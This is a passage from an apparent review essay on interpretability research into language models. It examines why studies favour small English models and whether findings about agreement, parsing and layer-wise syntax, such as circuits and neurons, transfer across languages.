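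The best evidence that researchers keep to small models comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). It covers 184 of the 411 works cited in a recent survey of interpretability, those that reported experiments on open-weight transformers since 2019. For each paper, it records the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. In 2019–2020, the median model released to the public was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

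Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign of engineering barriers. That's plausible, but researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones would produce the same pattern. The paper also introduces a service for running experiments on large models remotely, and its case for the service depends partly on those barriers existing. Also, the scores for BERT-style models are estimates, because most of those models had no recorded MMLU result.

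Building analysis tools for a model can take far more computing than running it. Barez and colleagues report that training one set of cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. These networks, which are related to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), replace a model's MLPs with sparse features so that researchers can trace circuits. Once someone has trained and published such tools, it makes sense for others to study the same model. *Pando* used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 because it was quick to experiment on and worked with the Gemma Scope SAEs and a published circuit tracer.

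Researchers chose BERT over Llama because of cost, but cost doesn't explain their choice of English over Finnish. mBERT, which covers both languages, is also free, has the same number of layers as BERT-base, and runs on a laptop.

### English treebanks and benchmarks

The availability of test data better explains the choice of language. Probing for grammar requires a treebank, a collection of sentences that annotators have marked for parts of speech and structure. For many years researchers usually chose the English Penn Treebank, whose text, Ruder and colleagues note, came entirely from the *Wall Street Journal*. Graichen and colleagues found that researchers concentrate on properties such as parts of speech, agreement and sentence structure, which existing language-processing tools make relatively easy to study, especially in English.

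A shortage of treebanks can explain why there is so little work on a language only if that language has no annotated text. The Universal Dependencies project has produced treebanks with a common annotation scheme for many languages, including several that have few studies, such as Hindi.

The default benchmark for behavioural tests is BLiMP, which covers 67 kinds of English contrast in 12 categories. Of the 42 studies in the syntax review that used a benchmark, 29 used BLiMP, 11 used CoLA (a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or not), and 3 used SyntaxGym; some used more than one. Benchmarks modelled on BLiMP now exist for other languages, but most came out several years later.

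BLiMP's influence is easy to overstate. Only one study in eight used any benchmark, and the 29 that used BLiMP make up less than 9% of the database. Even if all 29 tested only English, that would leave about 200 English-only studies that didn't use it. Its main attraction is that it makes results comparable, which allowed Graichen and colleagues to combine scores from 25 papers. However, only 11 of those papers gave results by category, and BLiMP covers only the parts of English grammar that fit neatly into minimal pairs.

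### The "square one" account

Ruder and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on what they call square one, the standard experiment in English. Researchers want to do something new, but a result is easiest to explain and publish if it differs from that standard in only one respect. Researchers who add interpretability therefore tend to keep the familiar model as well as the English data.

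Ruder and colleagues looked for the origin of this habit in teaching. They surveyed teachers of introductory NLP courses around the world about the first experiment they gave their students, and received 71 replies. More than three-quarters of these experiments used English data. Yet in about two-thirds of the classes, most students shared a native language other than English, and fewer than a quarter of the teachers were native English speakers. Of five well-known textbooks, four also used only English in their first experiment, and the fifth used English and French.

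Publishing may reinforce the habit. Conferences usually assign each paper to one subject area and choose reviewers from that area. A reviewer who specialises in interpretability may see little value in the extra work of testing a language such as Turkish, and researchers who depart from the standard setup also have to build their own datasets and baselines. Ruder and colleagues found that seven of the eight papers that won ACL's Test-of-Time awards in 2021 and 2022 had tested only English.

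All this is good evidence that the default exists, but weaker evidence that it causes later researchers to choose English. Ruder and colleagues present the effect of teaching as a hypothesis, and they have no data on whether reviewers reject multilingual interpretability papers more often. Like everyone else, the teachers may have picked English because the datasets were ready to use.

The shift from BERT to causal models shows that a default can change within a few years. Researchers had a strong reason to switch, because the most capable models were now causal. They have had no similar reason to stop using English, which most new models still handle best.

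### The case for a shared test model

Researchers have good reasons to study the same model. Suppose one team finds attention heads in GPT-2 that track the subject of a sentence, and another finds neurons in GPT-2 that store whether that subject is singular or plural. A third team can study how the two are connected. If the findings came from different models, it would first have to show that both components exist in one model. A shared model also makes it easier to compare methods and check earlier work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study on its original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, before running the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

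Ruder and colleagues consider a version of this argument. To measure the effect of a new technique, a researcher should hold everything else constant, and returning to the standard experiment does that. They reply that the factors may interact. In the simplest case, let t be 1 when the technique is present and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ be 1 for Finnish and 0 for English:

result = a + bt + cℓ + dtℓ

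An English-only experiment sets ℓ to 0, so it can measure b, the effect in English, but not d, the amount by which the effect in Finnish differs. The effect in Finnish is b + d. If d is large and negative, a technique that helps in English will do harm in Finnish, and more English experiments won't reveal it. Ruder and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't test every combination, the field would do better to spread its experiments across randomly chosen ones.

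That recommendation seems too strong for mechanistic work, where understanding one circuit can take months and random choices would leave many models barely explored. But the need for a shared model doesn't justify choosing an English one. mBERT could have been that shared model from 2018, although its English was somewhat weaker.

In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 133 of 138 people working in NLP considered interpretability research important, but some complained that its results don't scale up and have little effect on the most capable models. Studying BERT in detail is worthwhile if BERT resembles those models or matters in its own right. BERT itself has become less important as causal models have taken over, so the case for studying it now depends more on how closely it resembles the most capable models.

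### Whether findings transfer between models

The data in the syntax review show why this can't be assumed. On BLiMP, causal models scored about 9 percentage points lower than bidirectional models trained on the same amount of text. But Graichen and colleagues found no clear difference in more than 1,500 other results covering 113 languages. Causal models scored 1.8 points higher there, with a standard error of 3. The two datasets differ in tests, languages and models, so we can't tell which of these explains the discrepancy. A researcher with only the BLiMP results might well have concluded that bidirectional models are better at grammar in general.

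Findings about internal components raise a further problem, because it isn't obvious what would count as the same component in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes a model by its architecture A, its initial parameters θ and its training data D. Two models can share A and D but start from different random values of θ, and then the attention head that does a particular job may end up in a different place. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

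- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Induction heads meet several of these criteria. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. According to Trott's review of earlier work, these heads occur in models of many sizes, emerge at similar times in training and tend to sit at similar relative depths. They also work with heads that attend to the previous token.

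Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on that simpler kind, which he calls 1-back heads. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is the average attention that each token pays to the one before it:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

Here A_h(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. Trott calculated this for four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size and at 16 stages of training. The test sentences came from ten English stories, and the whole analysis ran on a laptop.

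The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model the strongest 1-back head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, depending only on the random start, and positions showed little agreement between model sizes. A claim such as "layer 3 tracks the previous word" may therefore be false even for a retrained copy of the same model.

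The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low, rise at around the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. The agreement on timing is more meaningful. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and did not intervene to check what they contribute to the model's predictions. He acknowledges that this is an easy case, because the component is simple and the models are closely related, but argues that a theory of generalisation should at least work there.

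Trott argues that such a theory would be needed even if automated tools could search every new model for its circuits, because researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits are alike or different. Barez and colleagues also warn that the cost of detailed circuit discovery can make it impractical for the largest models.

Moving to a different architecture is even harder. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks instead of to one MLP. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the rerouting. They also report that researchers have adapted several techniques to non-transformer models, including Mamba and RWKV, with varying success.

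Moving from an English model to a Turkish one changes the training data, which Trott calls D, but all the Pythia models in his test learned from the same, mainly English data. An equally controlled test of whether a component appears in models trained on different languages would require models that differ only in the language of their training text, ideally with several random seeds for each language.

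## Findings from English that changed in other languages

Few models differ only in the language of their training text, so researchers who want to check an English finding usually repeat the test in another language with whatever models already exist. If the result changes, the language's grammar is one possible reason among several, and it is often hard to tell which is responsible.

### Agreement in English and in Basque

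An early example comes from recurrent networks, which most researchers used before transformers. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a long short-term memory network (LSTM) could learn which noun an English verb agrees with. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The network received the start of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After training on about 121,500 examples, it made errors on only 0.83% of the test sentences.

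Most of these sentences are easy. A version of the network that was given only the common nouns had an error rate of just 4.2%. The hard sentences contain attractors, nouns like "cabinet" that stand between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%. Linzen and colleagues had trained this network specifically to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. An LSTM they trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

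Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, ran a similar test in Basque, where a verb agrees with up to three nouns. The ergative noun is the subject of a verb that has an object. The absolutive noun is that object, or the subject of a verb that has none. The dative noun is the indirect object. The researchers hid a verb and had the network predict whether each of the three was singular, plural or absent.

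| Noun the verb agrees with | Accuracy, all sentences (%) | Accuracy, simpler sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ergative | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| Absolutive | 93.8 | 97.2 |
| Dative | 98.0 | 99.1 |

The network's accuracy for the dative was 98.0%, close to the English result, but its recall was only 54.9%, so it missed nearly half of the datives. Accuracy can be this high because only about 3.5% of the sentences contain a dative, and a network that always predicted "absent" would score about 96.5%.

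A weaker network can't explain the lower scores. The Basque LSTM had three times as many hidden units as the English one and more than seven times as many training sentences, and its input included the words on both sides of the verb.

The Basque test is harder, though. English speakers rarely leave out the subject, but Basque speakers often do, because the verb already shows its number. Of the sentences whose verb marks a plural ergative, 55% contain no noun with the plural ergative ending. With the verb hidden, the network has to guess from context. Basque also has an ambiguous ending, *-ak*, which marks both the singular ergative and the plural absolutive:

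- *Pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu.*

This normally means "The person sees the trees", but it can also mean "The tree sees the people".

The "simpler sentences" in the table have a single verb and no word ending in *-ak*. Training and testing on these alone cut ergative errors from 12.9% to 7.4%, so ambiguity and sentence complexity account for a good part of the gap with English. The remaining errors include cases where the subject is missing and the rest of the sentence doesn't show its number.

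Ravfogel and colleagues designed a second task to avoid this problem. They removed the case endings from the nouns and had the network restore them, leaving the verbs intact to supply the missing information. The network reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.5% on the most common singular ending, *-a*, but only 65.0% on the dative plural. These results show that the network had difficulty with Basque, but the task has no English counterpart, so they don't show that Basque is harder than English.

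Ruder and colleagues present the Basque result as an example of how models can suit English, and link it to the LSTM's sensitivity to word order. Basque does have freer word order than English, but the experiments varied only endings, words and sentence complexity, so they can't show that word order was the cause. Ruder and colleagues also cite evidence that, at least in parsing, LSTMs transfer less well to distant languages than attention-based models do, so the Basque results are a poor guide to transformers.

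### A parsing method that suited English

In another case, the problem was the method used to read structure out of the model. English is mostly right-branching, meaning the main word of a phrase tends to come first and the rest nests to its right, as in "saw [the dog [that bit the boy]]". Japanese is mostly left-branching, so the main word tends to come last.

A series of papers from 2018 onwards used an algorithm by Shen and colleagues to recover phrase structure from recurrent language models. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, showed that the algorithm itself prefers right-branching structures. It works like this:

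- Each word gets a score from the model's internal state, such as how much the network forgets on reading that word.
- The algorithm cuts the sentence just before the word with the highest score (or just after it, if that word comes first).
- It then repeats this within each part until only single words remain.

The bias comes from repeating the cuts. After a cut, the highest-scoring word comes first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next cut must separate it from everything that follows. For example, if the first cut in "Some trees grow branches leftwards" falls before "grow", the algorithm has to split the rest into "grow" and "branches leftwards". It can then never find the phrase "grow branches", whatever the model has learned.

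For five words, the algorithm can produce 13 of the 14 possible binary trees. For ten words, Dyer and colleagues' formula gives 2,327 of 4,862, less than half.

They then measured how much the bias helps in English. With random scores, the algorithm reached an average F1 of 19.9 on the standard English test set, and its mirror image reached 16.8. Picking trees at random, without bias in either direction, gave 18.3. With scores from a trained LSTM, the algorithm reached 47.0 and the mirror image 33.8. The bias alone therefore adds a point or two, and most of the 47.0 must have another source. But the two versions of the parser use the same network and still differ by 13 points, which is a good reason to distrust the higher figure as a measure of the grammar the network has learned.

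Dyer and colleagues tested only English, so their expectation about left-branching languages was still a prediction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, found a neat way to test it. They reversed the order of the words in every English sentence, trained new models on the result, and compared the scores:

B = F1(original) − F1(reversed)

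Reversed English is left-branching but has the same vocabulary, subject matter, annotation and amount of text as the original. No pair of natural languages isolates branching direction this well. An unbiased method should give a gap B close to zero.

| Parsing algorithm | Source of scores | Language | Original | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | Random numbers | English | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
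| MART | Random numbers | Chinese | 19.90 | 9.51 | +10.39 |
| MART | Random numbers | German | 8.95 | 17.07 | −8.12 |
| MART | BERT | English | 35.82 | 19.52 | +16.30 |
| DIST | BERT | English | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |

Other researchers had used two parsing algorithms, MART and DIST, with BERT. MART is biased towards right-branching trees even when its input is random, so it does well on English and Chinese and badly on German, which Li and colleagues describe as leaning towards left-branching. The algorithm of Shen and colleagues gave a gap of +3.22 in English with random scores.

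With BERT's scores, MART reached 35.82 on English, exactly the same as a baseline that builds a purely right-branching tree for every sentence without using a model. DIST gave BERT a lower score on English but almost the same score in both directions, and both scores are well above the 18.3 for random trees. So BERT's activations contain some information about phrase structure, but much of MART's higher English score came from the parser.

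### Where grammar is found in the layers

Jawahar and colleagues (2019) concluded from English tests of BERT that surface features, such as sentence length, are easiest to read in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers, and meaning near the top. Later studies broadly support the finding about syntax. Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that used probing and reported where it worked best, which was most often in the middle layers. They add that researchers define "middle" and "upper" differently, and usually describe syntax as easier to read in the middle layers, not as absent elsewhere.

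A fair comparison between languages would run the same tests on the same models, as *RuSentEval* (2021) did for English and Russian with five multilingual models. The results for surface features and syntax followed similar trends across the layers in both languages. The syntax tests covered the depth of the sentence's tree and whether neighbouring words had been swapped.

In English, the subject's grammatical number was readable mainly from layer 5 upwards. In Russian, mBERT and mBART encoded it at a steady level from the first layer, while in LaBSE and MiniLM it became harder to read in the lower and middle layers and then easier towards the top.

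Russian word forms may explain part of this. Compare:

- The dog barked. / The dogs barked.
- *Sobaka layala.* / *Sobaki layali.*

In English only the noun changes, while in Russian the verb changes too. A probe for the subject's number therefore has more clues in the Russian words themselves and depends less on the model having identified which noun is the subject. If this is right, the probe was measuring somewhat different things in the two languages.

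In *Universal and Independent*, Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022) probed mBERT on 104 languages, using every grammatical category that the Universal Dependencies treebanks mark. Averaged over languages, number was easiest to detect at layer 3 of 12, pronoun type at layer 6, and all categories together at layer 5. The overall average fits the claim about syntax in the middle layers quite well. The earlier result for number doesn't contradict it, because number is partly a property of word forms.

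The claim that grammar is in the middle layers is too coarse. Results also depend on the model. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT's most informative neurons for a property were spread over all its layers, while those of other models were concentrated in fewer. This further complicates studies that compare separate monolingual models, as Otmakhova, Verspoor and Lau (2022) did with BERT models for English, Korean and Russian.

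### Agreement neurons

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared languages using interventions instead of probes. Earlier work on English had located neurons that affect subject–verb agreement. Mueller and colleagues looked for such neurons in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and checked whether the same neurons affected agreement across languages.

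Their method is a form of activation patching. Take the prompt "The doctor near the cars ___ it". The model should prefer "observes" to "observe", so the ratio

y = p(observe) / p(observes)

should be below 1. The researchers then patched in one neuron's activation from the same prompt with "doctors", which gives a new ratio, y′. The effect of the neuron is the relative change, averaged over many sentences:

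effect = mean of (y′ / y − 1)

For instance, if the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. A larger effect means the neuron contributes more to agreement.

The study applied this analysis to mBERT, to the multilingual causal model XGLM, and to a monolingual BERT-style model for each language. In the monolingual models, the important layers and neurons differed between languages, even though most of the languages are closely related. In the multilingual models, the same layers mattered in every language, including Finnish, which belongs to a different family. In every case, as in English, agreement followed one pattern across the layers when the verb came directly after the subject and another when words came between them.

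Effects that appear in the same layers across languages may involve different neurons. Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and sentence type, then counted how many neurons each pair of lists shared. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significantly above chance for every combination of sentence types, but in mBERT it was significant only for some combinations of sentence types in which words separate the subject from the verb.

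The overlap between two lists of neurons can be statistically significant even if most of the neurons differ. mBERT has 9,984 neurons in this analysis, so two random lists of 30 would share about 0.09 neurons on average, and would share at least one only 8.6% of the time. In XGLM, the overlap was significant, but Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons are specific to one language.

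"Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models" suggests that reading text from left to right may lead causal models to share more neurons between languages than masked models do. This is hard to establish from one multilingual model of each kind. XGLM, the causal model, also has about five times as many parameters as mBERT, twice as many layers, and different training text, and any of these differences could produce more sharing.

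The number of neurons involved also varied. The combined effect on simple agreement in mBERT peaked when Mueller and colleagues intervened on 8.7% of the neurons in English, 6.7% in German, 2.9% in Dutch and 29.8% in French. Generalizing from English alone would have underestimated the French figure by more than a factor of three. They treat French as an exception to a generally consistent pattern, but one large exception matters when this part of the comparison covers only four languages.

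*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), however, probes mBERT and reports significant overlap among the sets of 30 neurons most informative about grammatical number in Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. The two results are compatible because neurons informative about number in several languages needn't be the ones that determine the verb's form, and because the studies tested different words and mostly different languages.

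### Accuracy in 113 languages

The comparisons so far involve a few languages each. The 113-language data in which Graichen and colleagues found no clear difference between causal and bidirectional models are much broader. They consist of 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies, all from behavioural tests outside the standard benchmarks. The tests vary a great deal, so averaging the scores by language would mean little. The researchers used a mixed-effects regression instead, which has roughly this form:

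accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · causal + β₂ · support + phenomenon + u(model) + v(study) + error

Here "causal" is 1 for causal models and 0 for bidirectional ones. "Phenomenon" adjusts for what the test covers, since agreement, for example, is easier than negation. The terms u and v allow each model and each study to have generally higher or lower scores than the others.

"Support" is the language support class, a rating by Joshi and colleagues (2020) of how many digital resources a language has. Graichen and colleagues describe it as a five-level scale, and English is in the top class. The estimate for β₂ was 0.065 (standard error 0.003), so each step up the scale goes with an increase of about 6.5 percentage points in accuracy. The difference between the lowest and highest classes is then about 26 points, which is large for tests where guessing often scores 50%.

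The direction of this result is believable, but the estimate is probably less precise than its standard error suggests. The regression has no separate adjustment for each language, so it treats twenty scores from Welsh as twenty independent pieces of evidence about Welsh's support class, even though they all share whatever else is unusual about Welsh or its test data. The precision of the β₂ estimate therefore depends more on the number of languages than on the number of scores.

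Also, 77% of the scores for agreement and similar phenomena come from a single study, Jumelet and colleagues (2025). The term v corrects for that study being easier or harder overall, but not for it being harder specifically in languages with few resources, which could happen if, for example, the test sentences in those languages contained more errors. A good check would be to drop the study and see whether β₂ changes.

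The regression shows that languages with fewer resources have lower scores. It doesn't include grammatical features, such as word order or the number of cases, so it can't show that a model does poorly on Finnish because Finnish has many cases.

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still score poorly. Mueller and colleagues found that mBERT as a whole often had almost no preference for the correct verb, even though some groups of its neurons had a very strong one. Enough other neurons weakly favored the incorrect verb to cancel out this preference.

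### Other explanations for differences between languages

The most obvious alternative explanation is the amount of training text. Languages with a high support class usually have more of it, so β₂ may largely measure that amount. But this pattern can be hard to see in a single study. Serikov and colleagues write that their models do best on high-resource languages, yet mBERT's five best languages were Hungarian, Chinese, Urdu, Welsh and Slovak. Urdu and Welsh have far less text online than French or Spanish, which didn't make the top five.

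This odd ranking probably arose because Welsh and French were tested on different categories. Each language had its own set, about 19 on average. The weighted F1 score that Serikov and colleagues used could also distort the comparison, because it can be high when one value is much more common than the others. If 90% of the examples in a category have the same value, a probe that always predicts that value scores 0.85.

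Annotation also differs across languages. Serikov and colleagues started with treebanks for 172 languages but could use only those for 104. Some of the others had no annotation of word forms, and some used a different scheme. But Ruder and colleagues point out that making annotation guidelines consistent across languages may limit the analysis of languages that don't fit them well.

Tokenizers can limit which languages and words researchers can test. Mueller and colleagues' method required each subject and verb to be a single token. They had to leave out XLM-R, a newer multilingual model, because its tokenizer split too many of their words. The requirement also restricted them to very common words in languages with plenty of text. Their results may not apply to longer or rarer words, which matter most in a language like Finnish.

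Finally, a test designed for English may suit English better. *RussianSuperGLUE* (2020) compared mBERT in English and Russian on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model's overall results were similar in the two languages, but it did much better in English on several kinds of sentence, including those with ellipsis or prepositional phrases. The paper suggests that BERT's settings may suit English syntax, or that the test may concentrate on features that matter in English, but its data can't separate these explanations.

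Translation can hide differences between languages. Ruder and colleagues note that translated sentences often keep the word order and word choice of the original, which makes models look better at transferring between languages than they are. Mueller and colleagues found few shared neurons using sentences translated from English. Translation should, if anything, have made the languages look more alike, so it can't easily explain that result.

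### How much results vary within one language

If a circuit found for some task in English fails in Turkish, the change of language may not be the cause. It would help to know how often such a circuit fails on a different set of English sentences.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, provide figures for this. They took four tasks that are common in circuit research and wrote several variants of each, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant they found a circuit, in GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and then tested it on the other variants. Their measure was faithfulness:

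f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled as well. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The researchers counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

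| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%, transferred in both directions. In entity binding, the model receives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to output what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions that differed only in being about the eighth item.

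The 32% isn't a general rate, because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs and none of the tasks involves agreement. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred both ways. The figure is also based on a stricter standard than most research on other languages, which typically tests whether a finding from English holds in another language but not the reverse. Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Even so, more than a third of transfers failed without any change of language, so a single failed transfer from English to Turkish would be weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

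### Which claims survive

The parsing bias is the best supported of these findings. Dyer and colleagues proved that the parsing algorithm can't produce certain trees, and the test on reversed English rules out differences in vocabulary, annotation and the amount of training text as explanations. But the bias is in the parsing method, so it doesn't show that transformers handle right-branching languages better.

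The claim that most agreement neurons are specific to one language also holds up fairly well, because Mueller and colleagues included a baseline within each language. The lists of neurons overlapped much more when they changed only the type of sentence than when they changed the language. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports the finding of overlap across sentence types for large language models. The contrast between causal and bidirectional models needs to be tested on more than one model of each kind. The differences between monolingual models need a further check, because two English models with different random starting values might also use different layers, as Trott found for attention heads in Pythia.

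In *RuSentEval*, the English finding about layers held in Russian for syntax but changed for the number of the subject. The study used the same models for both languages, so differences between models can't explain the change, but differences in the amount of training text or the extra clues in Russian verbs could.

The Basque result shows that LSTMs don't predict agreement with 99% accuracy in every language. It doesn't establish that they learn Basque grammar less well than English grammar, because the Basque test requires more of the model and sometimes omits the information needed to answer. The link between accuracy and language support is probably real too, but its size is uncertain, and the regression doesn't separate the effects of grammar from those of training data.

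## Findings that hold across languages

Circuit research usually assumes that a mechanism found in one model will turn up in others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) calls this the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks will form similar circuits if they learn from similar data. English and Turkish text aren't obviously similar data, so generalising from English needs further evidence. That evidence could come from a multilingual model that uses the same components for several languages, or from separate models that learn the same mechanism from different languages. Researchers have looked far more often for shared components within one model, and they have found a good deal of sharing for grammar.

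### Early evidence from probing

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, tested whether mBERT represents sentence structure in the same way in different languages. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "cabinet" and "rust" are neighbours but two links apart, because "cabinet" depends on "keys" and "keys" depends on "rust". A structural probe learns a matrix B so that

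‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The structural probe's matrix B keeps only some directions of the activation, which form a syntactic subspace. Chi and colleagues found that such subspaces recover syntax tree distances in languages other than English and are approximately the same across languages. They also found clusters in mBERT's activations that largely match Universal Dependencies labels, such as subject and object, although mBERT was not trained on those labels.

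In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) examined whether languages share individual neurons in models such as mBERT and XLM-R, covering 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. The neurons most informative about a category overlapped significantly between languages. The overlap varied by category and tended to be greater between closely related languages with plenty of training text.

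Both results come from probing, so they don't show that the models use what the languages share. Mueller and colleagues used interventions to find agreement neurons, which overlapped across languages less clearly in mBERT than in XGLM.

### A number signal shared by English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did intervene. They started with English sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". By patching activations between singular and plural versions, they traced how Gemma 2B chooses between "has" and "have":

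- In the early layers, the information about number is at the subject noun.
- At layer 13, one attention head (head 7) moves it to the last position, where the model predicts the verb.
- The MLPs in that layer and later ones turn it into a preference for a verb form. A single neuron in layer 13 dominates that layer's contribution. It takes positive values after plural subjects, which favours "are" and "were", and negative values after singular ones, which favours "is" and "has".

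Principal component analysis then gave the direction u along which the head's output varies most. The outputs for singular and plural subjects fell on opposite sides of it.

The same head had the same role in Spanish sentences of the same kind. The Spanish circuit differed in that the MLP in layer 17 contributed more, partly through neurons that favour plural verbs in several languages but not in English.

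The main test was to add the English direction to the head's output a while the model processed Spanish:

a′ = a ± αu

Adding the direction made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the ten most probable next tokens at first included *era*, *es* and *fue* ("was", "is", "was"). After the intervention, *son* and *eran* ("are", "were") replaced them, while common words such as *de* and *en* stayed on the list. The direction therefore affects number without disrupting much else.

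Ferrando and Costa-jussà measure the effect as the average gap between the logits of the two verb forms (logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). In Gemma 2B, the gap changed sign for both singular and plural subjects. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, it changed sign for plural subjects but only shrank for singular ones. They chose α on separate sentences to make the intervention work, so the sign change shows that the English direction can control Spanish verbs, but not how much the model normally relies on it. They also warn against extending the result to more distant languages, since English and Spanish are related and both mark number on the verb.

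### Agreement in 29 languages

Two years later, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) reported a much broader test, which covered present-tense agreement in 29 languages and used six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model had to complete with the right verb form.

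To find the heads involved, they ran the model on the prompt with "I" and replaced one head's output with its output from the prompt with "he". Let Δ be the logit of the ending that suits "he" minus the logit of the ending that suits "I". The score for the head is then

recovery = (Δ(patched) − Δ(I)) / (Δ(he) − Δ(I))

A score of 0 means the head made no difference, and 1 means it restored the whole preference by itself. This gives a map of scores for each language, and the researchers correlated the maps' absolute values between languages within the same model.

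Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. The standard deviation was 0.32, so pairs varied widely. The average also depended on which subjects the prompts contrasted:

| Contrast | Spanish forms | Does the English verb change? | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you | hablo / hablas | No | 0.66 |
| I / he | hablo / habla | Yes | 0.62 |
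| he / they | habla / hablan | Yes | 0.55 |
| we / they | hablamos / hablan | No | 0.51 |

Sharing extends beyond the distinctions that English makes. It is highest for "I" and "you", which take the same verb form in English except with "be", so a study of ordinary English verbs couldn't have found it.

Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have no such endings, so for these languages Gidi and colleagues used a second measure, which was how much patching raised the logit of the correct form. On this measure, too, the languages with agreement resembled each other more than they resembled the four without it. English fell in between. In all six models, it was closer to the languages with agreement when the verb took *-s* than when it didn't. We'd expect this if a model has a common agreement mechanism that it uses whenever a language requires agreement.

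Noise could also explain some of the gap between the groups, and some of the shift in English, even if the model used the same heads throughout. If the verb has the same form after both pronouns, swapping the pronouns may hardly affect the verb's logit. The patching scores would then be small and noisy, which would lower the correlations.

The 0.59 is also hard to interpret without knowing what score two samples from the same language would get. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for agreement, using 75 circuits from five models. Circuits found with nouns of different frequencies overlapped about as much as circuits found with repeated samples at the same frequency. An imperfect match between two languages might therefore be partly due to which sentences were sampled.

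Gidi and colleagues also checked where the important heads attend. In languages with agreement, the top 20 heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without it. Heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages had similar attention profiles in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. But each profile has only three parts: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, which takes up most of the attention. Even the average profiles of the languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a high score here is weak evidence of a shared function.

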